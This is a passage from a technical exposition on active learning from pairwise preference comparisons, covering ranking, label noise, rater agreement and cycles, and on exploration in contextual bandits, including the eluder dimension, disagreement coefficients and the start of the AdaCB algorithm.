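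## Treating a comparison as a label: what the classification results then say

A comparison becomes an ordinary classification problem when the reward is linear in known features. Suppose each response to a question has two features, the number of correct claims and the length in hundreds of words, and a person's reward is the first minus half the second. Response a has features φ(a) = (5, 4) and response b has φ(b) = (2, 2), so their rewards are 3 and 1. With the weights w = (1, −0.5) and the difference in features z = φ(a) − φ(b) = (3, 2), the difference in reward is

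r(a) − r(b) = w·φ(a) − w·φ(b) = w·z = 2.

Apart from noise, the person prefers option a exactly when w·z is positive, so the answer is the label that a linear separator through the origin gives to the point z. In the Bradley–Terry model, the probability of preferring a is 1/(1 + exp(−w·z)), which is 88 per cent here. This model is logistic regression without an intercept. The separator passes through the origin because a constant added to every reward cancels in the difference between the two rewards. Swapping the options turns z into −z and reverses the label.

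Every result that holds for any input distribution carries over to comparisons. Linear separators through the origin have VC dimension d when there are d features, so noiseless passive learning takes on the order of d/ε comparisons, and Hanneke's 2025 agnostic bound still has the leading term dν²/ε². With two features, the learner only has to find the rate at which the person trades one for the other. The star number is then 2, and a form of binary search works. With three or more features, the star number is infinite, so in the worst case the learner needs at least on the order of 1/ε comparisons, even without noise. Kane and colleagues' results on inference dimension don't change this, because their learner can ask for labels as well as comparisons, whereas here the comparison is the only label.

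### How the feature differences are distributed

To do better than 1/ε, the learner needs the differences z to be well distributed. Proofs of the logarithmic rate for margin-based selection, such as the one in *Active and passive learning of linear separators under log-concave distributions* (Balcan and Long, 2012), assume that the inputs are log-concave. Here the inputs are differences between options, so a condition on the options themselves is not quite enough.

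If the two options in a pair are independent draws from the same log-concave distribution, their difference z is also log-concave, and its mean is zero because swapping the options only changes its sign. Rescaling the features then gives z the same spread in every direction, without changing which pairs a linear rule can separate.

The differences between real pairs may not be log-concave. Suppose half the responses to a question are refusals and half are full answers. Half of all random pairs then contain one of each, and their differences form two clumps on opposite sides of the origin. The differences for the other pairs form a third clump around zero. A log-concave density can't have three separate peaks. Balcan and Long extend their results to some mixtures of log-concave distributions, but only if the parts are not too far apart. *Sample and Computationally Efficient Learning Algorithms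 under S-Concave Distributions* (2017) bounds the disagreement coefficient for a wider family that includes heavier tails, but going from options to differences in that family would need a separate proof.

Pairs from a fixed list of items are also not independent, because they share items. A pool of 100 responses contains 4,950 pairs, but some determine others. If z₁ = a − b and z₂ = b − c, then a − c = z₁ + z₂. A proof that relies on independent inputs applies to pairs drawn afresh from a large population, but a fixed list needs a separate argument.

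### Ranking n items with about d·log n comparisons

Jamieson and Nowak (2011), in *Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons*, give such an argument for noiseless answers. They assume that each item has a known position in a d-dimensional space, that the person ranks the items by their distance from an ideal point the learner doesn't know, and that every answer agrees with that ranking. The learner has to find the complete ranking.

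This is the linear problem with one extra feature. If x is an item's position and p is the ideal point, take the reward to be minus the squared distance:

−‖x − p‖² = 2p·x − ‖x‖² − ‖p‖².

The last term is the same for every item and cancels in a comparison. What remains is linear in x and ‖x‖².

The possible saving comes from counting rankings. For any two items, the points equally far from both form a flat boundary, which in the plane is a line. The answer to a comparison tells the learner which side of that boundary the ideal point is on. Together the boundaries for all pairs cut the space into cells, and each cell corresponds to one ranking. For large n the number of cells is, within a factor of two,

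n^(2d) / (2^d · d!).

Each answer can at best halve the number of possible rankings, so the number of comparisons needed is at least the base-2 logarithm of that count, which is on the order of 2d·log₂ n. For 100 items in the plane, about 12.1 million rankings are possible, so the minimum is 24 comparisons. If nothing were known about the items, all 100! rankings would be possible and the minimum would be 525, which good sorting algorithms nearly achieve. With 99 or more dimensions, every ranking of 100 items is possible again, so knowing that the items have positions doesn't help.

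Jamieson and Nowak's algorithm is CAL applied to pairs. It takes the items in random order and considers comparing each new item with every earlier one, but asks only if the answer doesn't already follow from the items' positions and the previous answers. It provably asks about d·log n questions on average, ignoring constant factors.

1. The first k items divide the space into about k^(2d)/(2^d·d!) cells.
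2. The boundary between the new item and an earlier one crosses about k^(2(d−1))/(2^(d−1)·(d−1)!) of them.
3. If all rankings are equally likely, the probability that the comparison is still open is the ratio of these numbers, about 2d/k².
4. The new item has k possible comparisons, so it adds about 2d/k questions. Summing over all the items gives about 2d·ln n.

In simulations with 100 items and between 1 and 100 dimensions, the algorithm never used more than twice the minimum from the counting argument. The averaging matters, however, because in two or more dimensions some arrangements have a cell with n − 1 sides, and a learner may need n − 1 questions to confirm that the ideal point lies in it. This is the star-number problem again, since each side separates the cell from a different rival ranking.

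If the pairs are random, the learner needs almost all the comparisons to find the exact ranking. For 100 items in the plane, even a 50% chance of finding it takes about 3,500 of the 4,950 pairs. The gap between random and chosen pairs is this large partly because the ranking must be perfect, which means an error below one pair in 4,950. Jamieson and Nowak also show that if the learner correctly ranks m random items, any full ranking consistent with the positions and those answers misorders, on average, only a share of order d/m² of all pairs. With d = 2 and m = 20, that is half a per cent, ignoring constants. Choosing the questions therefore helps much less if a few misordered pairs are acceptable.

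All of this depends on knowing the item positions. Without features, the class consists of all orderings of n items. Ailon, Begleiter and Ezra (2011), in *Active Learning Using Smooth Relative Regret Approximations with Applications*, point out that arguments based only on the disagreement coefficient θ can then require labels for the entire pool. This is because moving one item can reverse any given pair, yet it changes at most n − 1 of the n(n − 1)/2 pairs, a share of at most 2/n. So the orderings within distance 2/n of the best one disagree about every pair, and θ is at least n/2. The VC dimension d is n − 1. For 100 items, θ·d is therefore at least 50 × 99 = 4,950, the number of pairs in the pool, although sorting the items takes little more than 525 noiseless answers.

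Ailon and colleagues replace the version space with a current best ranking. They estimate how many more or fewer mistakes every other ranking makes than the current one, to within a small fraction of the distance between the two, and then move to the ranking with the fewest estimated mistakes. Each round reduces the excess error by a constant factor. Only nearby rankings need precise estimates, which keeps the number of comparisons manageable even where the disagreement region covers all the pairs.

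### Answers near a tie

People answer unreliably when two options are nearly equal, and a disagreement-based learner ends up asking about such pairs. As the remaining weight vectors get closer to the true one, they rank only pairs with w·z close to zero differently. In the Bradley–Terry model, the probability of choosing either option in such a pair is close to 1/2.

This undermines the simplest way of handling noise, which is to put each question to several people and take the majority. If every answer is wrong with the same probability p, Jamieson and Nowak show that R votes per question give the correct ranking with probability at least

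1 − 2n·log₂(n)·exp(−(1 − 2p)²·R/2).

For 100 items and p = 0.16, a 95 per cent guarantee takes 45 votes per question. But for two items whose rewards differ by 0.1, p is 0.475, and the formula requires more than 8,000 votes. Complete rankings contain such pairs. If the rewards of 100 items follow a normal distribution with standard deviation 1.7, neighbours in the middle of the ranking differ by about 0.04.

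The Tsybakov condition from the previous section describes how common near-ties are. Let q be the probability that the person prefers the first option. In the Bradley–Terry model, q is within t of one half when |w·z| is at most ln((1/2 + t)/(1/2 − t)), which is about 4t for small t. Balcan and Long give the remaining fact: if z is log-concave and has unit spread in every direction, the density of its component along w is never above 1 and is at least 1/8 at zero. The share of pairs with |w·z| ≤ 4t is therefore proportional to t, or

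P(|q − 1/2| ≤ t) ≤ c·t,

where c depends on the length of w. Suppose the components of z are standard normal and w has length 2.4. Then 6.7 per cent of pairs have a q between 0.45 and 0.55, and 13.4 per cent have a q between 0.40 and 0.60. Doubling t doubles the share.

The exponent of t is 1, so α/(1 − α) = 1 and α = 1/2. Here Hanneke and Yang's worst-case rates are of order d/ε^1.5 for passive learning and d/ε for active learning, and the infinite star number does not affect them. Dividing the target error by ten multiplies the number of comparisons by about 32 for passive learning and by 10 for active learning. Active learning loses its logarithmic rate because of near-ties, but its rate still has a better power of ε than the passive one.

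### What a logistic fit to random pairs achieves

That advantage may not be real when the Bradley–Terry model is correct. The d/ε^1.5 rate is for the worst problem with this amount of noise, where answers far from the boundary may carry no information about where the boundary is. A learner that knows the curve is logistic can still learn from those answers. Whether a person chooses the better option 90 or 95 per cent of the time gives information about the weights, even though it is clear in both cases which option is better.

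The following calculation estimates how well logistic regression does on random pairs. It assumes that the linear Bradley–Terry model holds exactly, everybody has the same weights w, the d components of z are independent standard normal, and there are enough comparisons for the usual large-sample formulas to apply. Let B be the length of w and J the average of q(1 − q) over random pairs.

1. After n comparisons, the fitted weights miss the true ones by a random amount with variance 1/(nJ) in each of the d − 1 directions perpendicular to w.
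2. The fitted separator is therefore tilted by an angle ψ, where ψ² is about (d − 1)/(n·J·B²).
3. The tilt reverses the prediction for a share of pairs proportional to ψ. These are near-ties, so each reversal adds an error that is itself proportional to ψ. The total added error is about 0.1·B·ψ².
4. Putting these together, the added error is ε ≈ 0.1·(d − 1)/(B·J·n).

So n grows as d/ε, which is the worst-case active rate, even though the learner doesn't choose any of the pairs. With 100 features and B = 2.4, J is about 0.135. Reaching an added error of 0.01 takes about 3,050 random comparisons, and reaching 0.001 takes about 30,500.

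Choosing the pairs still reduces the constant. Each answer contributes information about the weights in proportion to q(1 − q), which reaches its maximum of 1/4 at a tie. Near-ties are the best pairs for estimating w because the probability of the answer is most sensitive to the weights there, even though they are the worst pairs for finding out which option is better. If every question were a near-tie, J in the formula would rise from 0.135 to 0.25, and the totals for the two levels of error would each fall by a factor of 1.85, to about 1,650 and 16,500.

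*Convergence Rates of Active Learning for Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (Chaudhuri, Kakade and colleagues, 2015) measures error by how well the fitted model predicts the probabilities of the answers. It proves that when a model of this type is correct, the error falls as 1/m after m labels, provided that the inputs cover all the directions that matter. Choosing inputs well or badly changes only the factor multiplying 1/m. The paper's algorithm reaches the best possible factor in two stages. It labels a few random inputs to get a rough fit, then uses that fit to choose all the remaining inputs in one batch, so a learner of this kind has little need to adapt after every answer.

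Mussmann and Liang (2018), in *On the Relationship between Data Efficiency and Error for Uncertainty Sampling*, study logistic regression with queries close to the current boundary. If the features perpendicular to w are independent of the component along it, the saving approaches (1/4)/J, the ratio used above. They show that this ratio is between 1/(4ν) and 1/(2ν) for a distribution that is symmetric about the boundary, where ν is the error rate of the best classifier. On 21 real datasets, the saving was at least threefold whenever the error was below 10 per cent. But in a simulation with two overlapping clusters, where the best possible error was about 21 per cent, the saving never reached a factor of 1.1. Comparisons between similar responses are more like this simulation, so the calculated factor of 1.85 may be optimistic for realistic sample sizes.

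If real answers don't follow the logistic curve, the distant pairs can pull the fitted boundary away from the best one, as happened with the straight lines in the regression example above. Questions near the boundary are less affected.

### When random pairs are mostly uninformative

The factor in front of 1/m isn't always close to 2. *Near-Polynomially Competitive Active Logistic Regression* (Zhou, Price and Nguyen, 2025) gives an example with two inputs, a common one at z = 0 and a rare one at z = 1. All weight vectors predict 50 per cent at z = 0, so labels there carry no information. For comparisons, z = 0 corresponds to a pair of options with identical features. If 999 of every 1,000 random pairs are like this, a passive learner needs about 1,000 comparisons to get one useful answer, while an active learner can ask the useful question every time. This could matter when comparing responses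 from a language model that often gives almost the same response twice.

A simple algorithm can remove identical pairs, but less obvious cases need a more elaborate one. Disagreement-based methods don't apply directly, because it is unclear what disagreement means when hypotheses predict probabilities. Two different weight vectors give at least slightly different probabilities for almost every pair, so a rule that queries whenever predictions differ would query nearly every pair. Zhou and colleagues instead measure how much the hypotheses disagree.

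1. Give every weight vector the same weight in a prior distribution.
2. For each pair, compute the average prediction and how far individual predictions diverge from it. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares two probability distributions.
3. Ask about the pair with the largest average divergence.
4. Multiply the weight of each vector by the probability it gave to the observed answer, and repeat.

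The final version samples weight vectors in a way that stops the prior from concentrating too early, and asks each question twice. Zhou and colleagues compare it with the best possible algorithm for the same set of pairs. Suppose that algorithm needs m comparisons to reach a error of order ε², or smaller still when there are many features. Their method then needs at most a power of m comparisons, times logarithmic factors, to reach a far looser target, an error of order ε. So if exponential savings are possible on a particular problem, their method achieves them too.

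This guarantee is useful when the learner would learn nothing from most pairs. It is much less useful when random comparisons are already reasonably informative, since a power of m can be far larger than m, and the possible saving in the calculation above was less than a factor of two. The guarantee also assumes that the true probabilities are exactly logistic. It measures error as the root-mean-square difference between predicted and true probabilities, so a learner may have to get the probabilities right even for pairs where the preferred option is obvious.

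### What agreement between raters implies

For an actual dataset of preferences, the noise level ν is unknown, but it is easy to measure how often two raters agree. If both raters independently prefer the first option with probability q, they agree with probability

q² + (1 − q)² = 1 − 2q(1 − q).

Suppose that two raters agree on 73 per cent of pairs. If all pairs are equally hard and each rater picks the less popular option with probability q, then q(1 − q) must be 0.135, so q is about 0.16. With ν at that value, active learning reduces the worst-case leading term by a factor of 1/ν, or about six.

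Equal difficulty is the most favourable assumption. The same 73 per cent agreement rate could arise if 46 per cent of pairs were obvious and 54 per cent were coin tosses, in which case ν would be 27 per cent and the factor would be 3.7. Every other mixture of easy and hard pairs gives a value in between. The normally distributed differences in the calculation above also produce 73 per cent agreement, with ν at about 19.5 per cent and a factor of 5.1.

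Equal difficulty also contradicts the reward model. In the Bradley–Terry model, the three pairs formed from three items can be equally hard to judge only if all three items are tied. A pair on which raters err 16 per cent of the time has a reward difference of 1.65. If A beats B by 1.65 and B beats C by 1.65, then A beats C by 3.3, and raters err on that pair less than 4 per cent of the time.

If all pairs were equally hard, a factor of six would be too pessimistic. There would be no near-ties, so the noise would be bounded (Massart) noise. Hanneke and Yang's bounds for this case include a factor of 1/(1 − 2β)², where β is the error rate of a single answer. For β = 0.16, this factor is about 2.2. If feature differences also had a log-concave distribution, the logarithmic rate would still hold by Balcan and Long's results. The noise would then roughly double the number of comparisons, and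 the saving over passive learning would grow without limit as ε shrinks.

Four raters per pair are enough to test the assumption, but three are not. Three raters all agree with probability 1 − 3q(1 − q), and the average of this over all pairs depends only on how often two raters agree. Four raters split evenly with probability 6q²(1 − q)², and the average of that also depends on how difficulty varies between pairs. If two raters agree 73 per cent of the time, four would split evenly on 11 per cent of pairs if all pairs were equally hard, on 15 per cent if the differences were normally distributed, and on 20 per cent if every pair were either obvious or a coin toss.

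The saving over a logistic fit is simpler to calculate. J is half the disagreement rate, so under Mussmann and Liang's conditions the factor (1/4)/J becomes

1 / (2 × disagreement rate),

however difficulty varies among the pairs. The table gives both kinds of saving for several agreement rates. The middle columns assume that the best linear rule predicts the more popular option for every pair, and the last column assumes that the Bradley–Terry model is correct.

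| Agreement between two raters | Error rate ν | Reduction in the worst-case leading term | Saving over a logistic fit to random pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 23–35% | 2.9 to 4.4 times | 1.4 times |
| 73% | 16–27% | 3.7 to 6.2 times | 1.9 times |
| 80% | 11–20% | 5 to 8.9 times | 2.5 times |
| 90% | 5–10% | 10 to 19 times | 5 times |

The two savings differ because they are measured against different passive learners. The worst-case bound must allow for errors of any kind, while the logistic fit gets much of the benefit from its model. The last column is more relevant to a team that already trains a reward model on random pairs by logistic regression, unless many of its pairs are uninformative for other reasons.

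### Raters who want different things

The agreement rate doesn't show why raters disagree. Two people may both find a pair hard, or each may be certain and prefer the opposite option. Suppose half the raters like long answers and half like short ones, with a reward difference of 3 in each direction. Each rater then chooses the same way 95 per cent of the time, but across the whole group each option wins half the time. A learner with a single set of weights can't distinguish this from a tie. Small changes in the weights reverse its prediction, so it may keep querying the pair.

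Repeating some questions with the same person can help to separate the two cases, although people who remember their first answer will look too consistent. If individuals are consistent but the groups disagree with each other, the learner can give each group its own weights. In the example, this reduces the noise on that pair from 50 to 5 per cent. However, with two groups the learner must estimate 2d weights instead of d, and the bounds grow in proportion.

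Combining raters can also produce cycles. Suppose three raters have the following rankings, from best to worst:

| Rater | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Each rater's preferences are transitive, but two out of three raters prefer A to B, two out of three prefer B to C, and two out of three prefer C to A. Predicting the majority's choice for each pair is wrong one third of the time. A reward function has to rank the three items, so it gets at least one majority preference wrong, and its error rate over the three pairs is at least 4/9, or 44 per cent. This is an agnostic problem in the strict sense, because no reward function matches the best possible predictor, and collecting more comparisons cannot close the gap of 11 percentage points.

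An active learner may miss a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. After learning the first two results, an algorithm like Jamieson and Nowak's infers that A beats C and never queries that pair. Randomly chosen pairs would eventually include A against C and expose the contradiction. Ailon and colleagues' method tolerates cycles because it allows arbitrary answers and looks only for a ranking that disagrees with nearly as few of them as possible.

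Another response is to change the target to the Borda score, which is an item's average probability of winning against the other items. This score is defined even when preferences are not transitive. In the example, all three scores are 0.5. *Active Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons and when Parametric Assumptions Don't Help* (2016) studies how to find the k items with the highest scores without assuming a reward function. Finding them by comparing random pairs takes on the order of n·log n/g² comparisons, where g is the gap between the scores of items k and k + 1. For 100 items and a gap of 0.05, that is about 184,000 comparisons, ignoring constants. An active learner can need far fewer if most items have scores well away from the cut-off, because it can stop asking about those items early.

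*Interestingness First Classifiers* (2025) found no such benefit in a small practical test. Active ranking and simply counting wins gave almost equally accurate estimated scores on two datasets, with budgets of 8 to 256 comparisons. The confidence bounds were so cautious that many pairs stayed unresolved. Counting wins also lets people answer all the questions at once, without waiting for earlier answers as active ranking must.

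### Asking the same question again

The theory of noisy labels often treats every answer as an independent draw with the same probability. Zhou and colleagues' algorithm relies on this assumption when it asks each question twice. Suppose the true probability of a yes for a pair is one half, and almost all the prior weight is split evenly between two wrong hypotheses, one predicting yes with certainty and the other no. Their average prediction is then also one half. A single answer eliminates one wrong hypothesis but strengthens the other, and on average the true hypothesis gains nothing by the algorithm's measure of progress. Two answers have a 50 per cent chance of differing, which would eliminate both wrong hypotheses.

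If one person gives both answers and simply repeats the first, the answers never differ, and the learner becomes more confident in a wrong hypothesis. Asking two different people avoids this problem if the goal is to learn what a random rater would say. If the goal is to learn what one particular person prefers, independent repetitions are not available.

Jamieson and Nowak treat this case as persistent errors, where the answer to a question is wrong with probability p and asking again gives the same answer. The learner then can't reliably tell apart two rankings that differ in only one pair. It can still get indirect evidence about the order of two items i and j from items that may lie between them. For each such item k, it asks for comparisons of i with k and k with j. If i beats k and k beats j, that counts as a vote for i, and if both answers go the other way, it counts as a vote for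 j. With enough votes the majority is reliable, even though no question is repeated. But close neighbours have few items between them, so the algorithm skips an item when it can't find enough votes. It is guaranteed to produce an approximate ranking with on the order of d·log² n/(1 − 2p)² questions.

They tested the method on human judgments of how similar 100 audio recordings were to each other. For each recording, the algorithm ranked the others by similarity to it, using two- or three-dimensional positions that the researchers had fitted to the same judgments.

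| | Two dimensions | Three dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs queried | 14.5% | 18.5% |
| Pairs the fitted positions misorder, using all the data | 23% | 21% |
| Pairs the algorithm misorders | 31% | 29% |

The algorithm came within eight percentage points of the fitted positions while using less than a fifth of the comparisons. It still needed around 700 comparisons in two dimensions, compared with a minimum of 24 for noiseless answers. More than a fifth of the judgments didn't fit the geometric model, and asking the same people again would not have shown whether those judgments were mistakes or preferences that the model can't express.

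## Disagreement in bandit problems: uncertainty that matters for the choice of action

So far the learner has only had to predict. It could choose any question, and wrong guesses during training carried no penalty. In a bandit problem, the learner acts in every round, loses reward when it picks a poor action, and sees only that action's reward.

A learner whose actions determine what it observes can get stuck on a worse action. Suppose action A pays 1 with probability 0.6 and action B with probability 0.7. The learner tries each once and from then on plays the one with the higher average. With probability 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18, A pays on its first try and B doesn't. B's average is then 0 and A's always stays above 0, so the learner plays A forever and never gets the observations of B that could correct its mistake. Over 10,000 rounds, this loses 1,000 in expected reward.

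Accurate predictions don't guarantee good choices. Russo and Van Roy (2013), in *Eluder Dimension and the Sample Complexity of Optimistic Exploration*, give an example with n actions, where one has a reward of 1 and the rest have a reward of 0. The class of possible reward functions has a VC dimension of only 1, but with 1,000 actions the learner tries about 500 with no reward, on average, before it finds the one with a reward.

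### Confidence sets and width

A reward function f gives every context x and action a an expected reward f(x, a). For brevity, call the pair (x, a) an input. The true function f* belongs to a known class, and the rewards the learner sees are noisy. Its version space is now a confidence set. The learner finds the function f̂ that fits the past rewards best by least squares, and keeps every function close to f̂ on the inputs it has played:

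F = { f : the sum over past rounds of (f(x, a) − f̂(x, a))² is at most β }.

For a finite class of N functions, Russo and Van Roy set β to 8η²·log(N/δ) plus a small correction, where η measures the size of the noise. With high probability, f* then stays in the set in every round. In each round, the squared error of a function f exceeds that of f* by (f − f*)² on average. A function that is far from f* on the played inputs therefore builds up extra error, and noise can offset only a limited amount of it.

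The width of the confidence set at an input is the largest difference between the rewards that two of its functions predict there:

w(x, a) = the largest value of f(x, a) − g(x, a) over f and g in F.

If β = 4 and the learner has played an input 100 times, every remaining function is within √(4/100) = 0.2 of f̂ at that input, so the width is at most 0.4. At an input it has never played, the width depends on how much the values of functions in the class at other inputs restrict their values at that one.

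### Optimism and disagreement

An optimistic learner gives each action the highest reward that any function in F predicts for it, called the upper confidence bound or UCB, and plays the action with the highest bound. This prevents the trap above, because an action that the learner has rarely tried keeps a high bound. Write U(a) for the bound, a* for the best action and a for the one played. As long as f* is in the confidence set,

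f*(a*) ≤ U(a*) ≤ U(a), so f*(a*) − f*(a) ≤ U(a) − f*(a) ≤ w(a).

The reward lost in a round is therefore at most the width at the input the learner played. Russo and Van Roy (2013), in *Learning to Optimize Via Posterior Sampling*, prove a similar bound for posterior sampling, also called Thompson sampling, a method from 1933 that plays each action with the probability that it is best given the data. Their bound holds on average over the prior.

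For each function in F, a disagreement-based learner finds the best action in the current context and adds it to a set of candidates. If the set contains only one action, the learner plays it and doesn't need feedback, however uncertain the reward is. Sekhari and colleagues use this rule to decide when to ask for a comparison.

The optimistic action is always a candidate, since the function that gives it the highest bound also ranks it first. So if there is only one candidate, both learners play it. They can still differ in what they query, and when there are several candidates, they can also differ in what they play. Suppose only two functions, f and g, are left.

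| Context | Reward of A under f and g | Reward of B under f and g | Optimistic action | Width there | Candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90, 0.40 | 0.70, 0.20 | A | 0.50 | A |
| 2 | 0.52, 0.48 | 0.50, 0.50 | A | 0.04 | A, B |
| 3 | 0.80, 0.70 | 0.50, 0.75 | A | 0.10 | A, B |

If feedback costs money, an optimistic learner might pay for it whenever the width at its chosen action exceeds, say, 0.05. It would then pay in context 1, where A is better by 0.2 under both functions, but not in context 2, where f and g have different best actions. The disagreement-based learner pays in context 2 and not in context 1.

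Neither rule is clearly right here. Choosing the wrong action in context 2 loses only 0.02, and telling 0.52 from 0.48 takes on the order of 1/0.04² = 625 observations. About four observations of A's reward in context 1 would show which function is correct, and so which action is better in context 2, but the disagreement-based learner does not collect them. If the feedback is a comparison between A and B, however, the learner loses nothing by skipping context 1, because both functions predict the same difference in reward there and therefore the same answers.

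In context 3 the two learners may play different actions. The optimistic learner keeps playing A until it can tell 0.80 from 0.70, which takes about 100 rounds. A learner that picks at random among the candidates also plays B, where the functions differ by 0.25 and about 16 rounds are enough to tell them apart. If g is correct, those 16 rounds add no regret, while the optimistic learner's 100 rounds add about 5. If f is correct, the 16 rounds add about 5 and the optimistic learner has no regret.

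### The eluder dimension

Optimism works well if the widths at the inputs it plays shrink quickly. Russo and Van Roy introduced the eluder dimension to measure how long that can take. The name comes from a politician who can elude reporters only as long as each new statement doesn't follow from her earlier ones.

An input z is ε-independent of earlier inputs z₁, …, zₙ if the class contains two functions f and g that nearly agree on all of those but not on z:

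√( (f(z₁) − g(z₁))² + … + (f(zₙ) − g(zₙ))² ) ≤ ε, but f(z) − g(z) > ε.

The eluder dimension at scale ε is the length of the longest sequence in which every input is ε′-independent of the inputs before it, for some fixed ε′ ≥ ε.

If rewards are linear in two features, f(z) = w·z, where w and z have length at most 1, then two weight vectors differ by some v = (v₁, v₂) of length at most 2. Suppose ε is 0.1 and the learner plays (1, 0) and then (0, 1). The second input is independent of the first, because weights that agree on the first feature can still differ by up to 2 on the second. Any two functions that nearly agree on both inputs have v₁² + v₂² ≤ 0.01, so v has length at most 0.1. This means v·z can't exceed 0.1 for any z, and the sequence ends after two inputs.

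Shorter inputs reveal less, so they can make a longer sequence. Suppose the learner plays only inputs of the form (c, 0). The first is independent if c is just above 0.05, since v₁ can be as large as 2. Each later one is independent exactly when its c² is larger than the sum of the previous squares. The sum therefore at least doubles each time, and starting from 0.05² = 0.0025, ten inputs fit before c would have to exceed 1. Ten more of the form (0, c) can be added in the same way, so the eluder dimension is at least 20. At ε = 0.01 the same construction gives 34. With d features, the eluder dimension is of order d·log(1/ε). *Understanding the Eluder Dimension* (Li, Foster and colleagues, 2021) includes a proof that this can't be improved.

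### From the eluder dimension to regret

Russo and Van Roy prove that the width at the played input exceeds ε in at most

(4β/ε² + 1) · D

rounds, where D is the eluder dimension at scale ε. The proof is a counting argument.

1. Suppose the width at the current input exceeds ε. Then two functions in the confidence set differ by more than ε there.
2. If the current input depends on some group of earlier inputs (meaning that it isn't ε-independent of them), the squared differences of these two functions over the group must add up to more than ε². If it depends on K separate groups, the total is more than K·ε².
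3. Both functions are within √β of f̂ on the past inputs, so they are within 2√β of each other, and the total is at most 4β. Hence K is below 4β/ε².
4. Now sort the wide inputs into K groups as they arrive, putting each into a group of which it is independent. No group can hold more than D inputs. After K·D inputs at most, a new one depends on every group. Step 3 rules that out once K reaches 4β/ε², which limits how many wide inputs there can be.

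With β = 4, ε = 0.1 and D = 20, the width exceeds 0.1 in at most about 32,000 rounds, no matter how long the learner runs or how many actions there are. Summing the widths over all rounds gives regret of order √(D·log N·T) after T rounds, with D taken at a very fine scale. For linear rewards this is d·√T up to logarithmic factors, which is nearly the best possible.

The bound improves if the best action beats every other by at least Δ in every context. Each mistake then loses at least Δ, so it can happen only when the width is at least Δ. Mistakes that lose between Δ and 2Δ happen in at most about 4βD/Δ² rounds, for a total loss of at most about 8βD/Δ. For mistakes that lose between 2Δ and 4Δ, the bound on the number of rounds is a quarter as large and the bound on the total loss is half as large, and both keep shrinking by the same factors each time the range doubles. Adding up the losses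 gives a regret of at most about 16βD/Δ, which depends on T only through logarithms. *Instance-Dependent Complexity of Contextual Bandits and Reinforcement Learning* (Foster, Rakhlin and colleagues, 2020) proves a bound of this kind for contexts that arrive in any order.

### Where the eluder dimension is very large

In the example with one paying action among n, the eluder dimension is n, because a reward of 0 says almost nothing about the actions still to be tried. Small changes to a linear model can have the same effect. A ReLU neuron, the basic unit of many neural networks, outputs w·z + b when that number is positive and 0 otherwise. Li and colleagues show that if w and b together have length at most R, the eluder dimension for d features is at least

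(R/(4ε))^(d/2).

With R = 1, ε = 0.025 and 20 features, that is 10 billion. A neuron can be 0 everywhere except on a small cap of the sphere, and the sphere has room for a huge number of caps that don't contain each other's centres. Each observation of 0 rules out only one or a few of these caps.

The problem comes from the flat part of the curve. For a curve that rises everywhere, Russo and Van Roy's bound on the eluder dimension is the bound for the linear case multiplied by the squared ratio of the curve's steepest slope to its flattest. For the logistic curve with reward differences of up to 10, that ratio is about 5,500 and its square about 30 million. Li and colleagues note that nobody knows whether the square is necessary.

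A problem with a large eluder dimension isn't necessarily hard. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) shows that another algorithm does better than optimism on single ReLU neurons. The eluder dimension can also be small when there is no simple linear model underneath. A parity function outputs 1 or −1 depending on whether an even or odd number of chosen bits are set. For 20 bits, the class of parities has an eluder dimension of at most 20, but writing the class as a linear model passed through any increasing function takes at least 1,023 features.

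### Disagreement coefficients for policies and for rewards

The eluder dimension allows for the worst possible order of inputs. If contexts are random draws from a fixed distribution, the disagreement coefficient can replace it. Foster and colleagues study this case with a finite number A of actions, a class of N reward functions and a gap Δ in every context. In a bandit problem without contexts, good algorithms have regret of order A·log T/Δ. With contexts, no algorithm achieves the analogous A·log N/Δ for every class.

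The arrangement used to define the star number shows why. Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely contexts and two actions. Under f*, action A is best in every context. Each of 1,000 rival functions makes B best in just one context, a different one for each function. The learner therefore has to test B in every context. Each test takes on the order of 1/Δ² rounds, and each round adds Δ to the regret, so the total regret is of order 1,000/Δ, even though log N is only about 7.

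Each reward function f implies a policy, the rule that plays the action f ranks first, and π* is the policy of f*. The policy disagreement coefficient is

θ_pol(ε₀) = the largest value, over all ε ≥ ε₀, of P(some policy that differs from π* on at most a share ε of contexts differs from it at x) / ε.

With two actions, θ_pol is the coefficient θ from classification. In the example, each rival differs from π* on 0.1 per cent of contexts, and every context has at least one rival that differs from π* there, so θ_pol is 1,000.

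A policy coefficient ignores how far apart the rewards are. Foster and colleagues therefore define a second one. Let ‖f − f*‖ be the root-mean-square difference between f and f*, for random contexts and actions chosen by some rule p. The value-function disagreement coefficient is the largest value of

(t²/ε²) · P(some f with ‖f − f*‖ ≤ ε has |f(x, a) − f*(x, a)| > t),

over all rules p, all t above a chosen Δ₀ and all ε above a chosen ε₀. The factor in front comes from what one function can do alone. If its root-mean-square error is 0.01, it can be off by more than 0.1 on at most 0.01²/0.1² = 1 per cent of inputs. A coefficient of 20 means that all such functions together can be off by that much on at most 20 per cent.

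For linear rewards with d features φ, the value-function coefficient is at most d, whatever the distribution. Let Σ be the average of φφᵀ. A weight vector within distance ε of the true one can change the predicted reward at φ by at most ε·√(φᵀΣ⁻¹φ). The change can exceed t only if φᵀΣ⁻¹φ exceeds t²/ε². Since φᵀΣ⁻¹φ has average d, Markov's inequality bounds the probability of this by d·ε²/t².

The policy coefficient has no such bound, because under some distributions linear separators can cut off single points on a circle from the rest. A gap of Δ between the expected reward of the best action and that of any other removes this problem. For f to rank the wrong action first, its prediction must be off by at least Δ/2 for one of the two actions, so smaller errors don't matter. A worst case for linear classification, where the learner sees only labels, therefore need not be a worst case for a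 learner that sees rewards.

### AdaCB

Foster and colleagues' algorithm, AdaCB (for "adaptive contextual bandits"), combines the set of candidates with random exploration. It works in epochs that double in length. At the start of each epoch, it does the following.

1. Fit f̂ to the past rewards by least squares.
2. Keep all functions whose total squared error is within a margin of the lowest.
3. Set a number γ that controls how strongly to favour the actions f̂ rates highly.

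In each round it finds the candidates for the current context. If only one is left, AdaCB plays it. Otherwise, with k candidates, it plays each one other than f̂'s favourite with probability

1 / (k + γ · (shortfall in predicted reward)),

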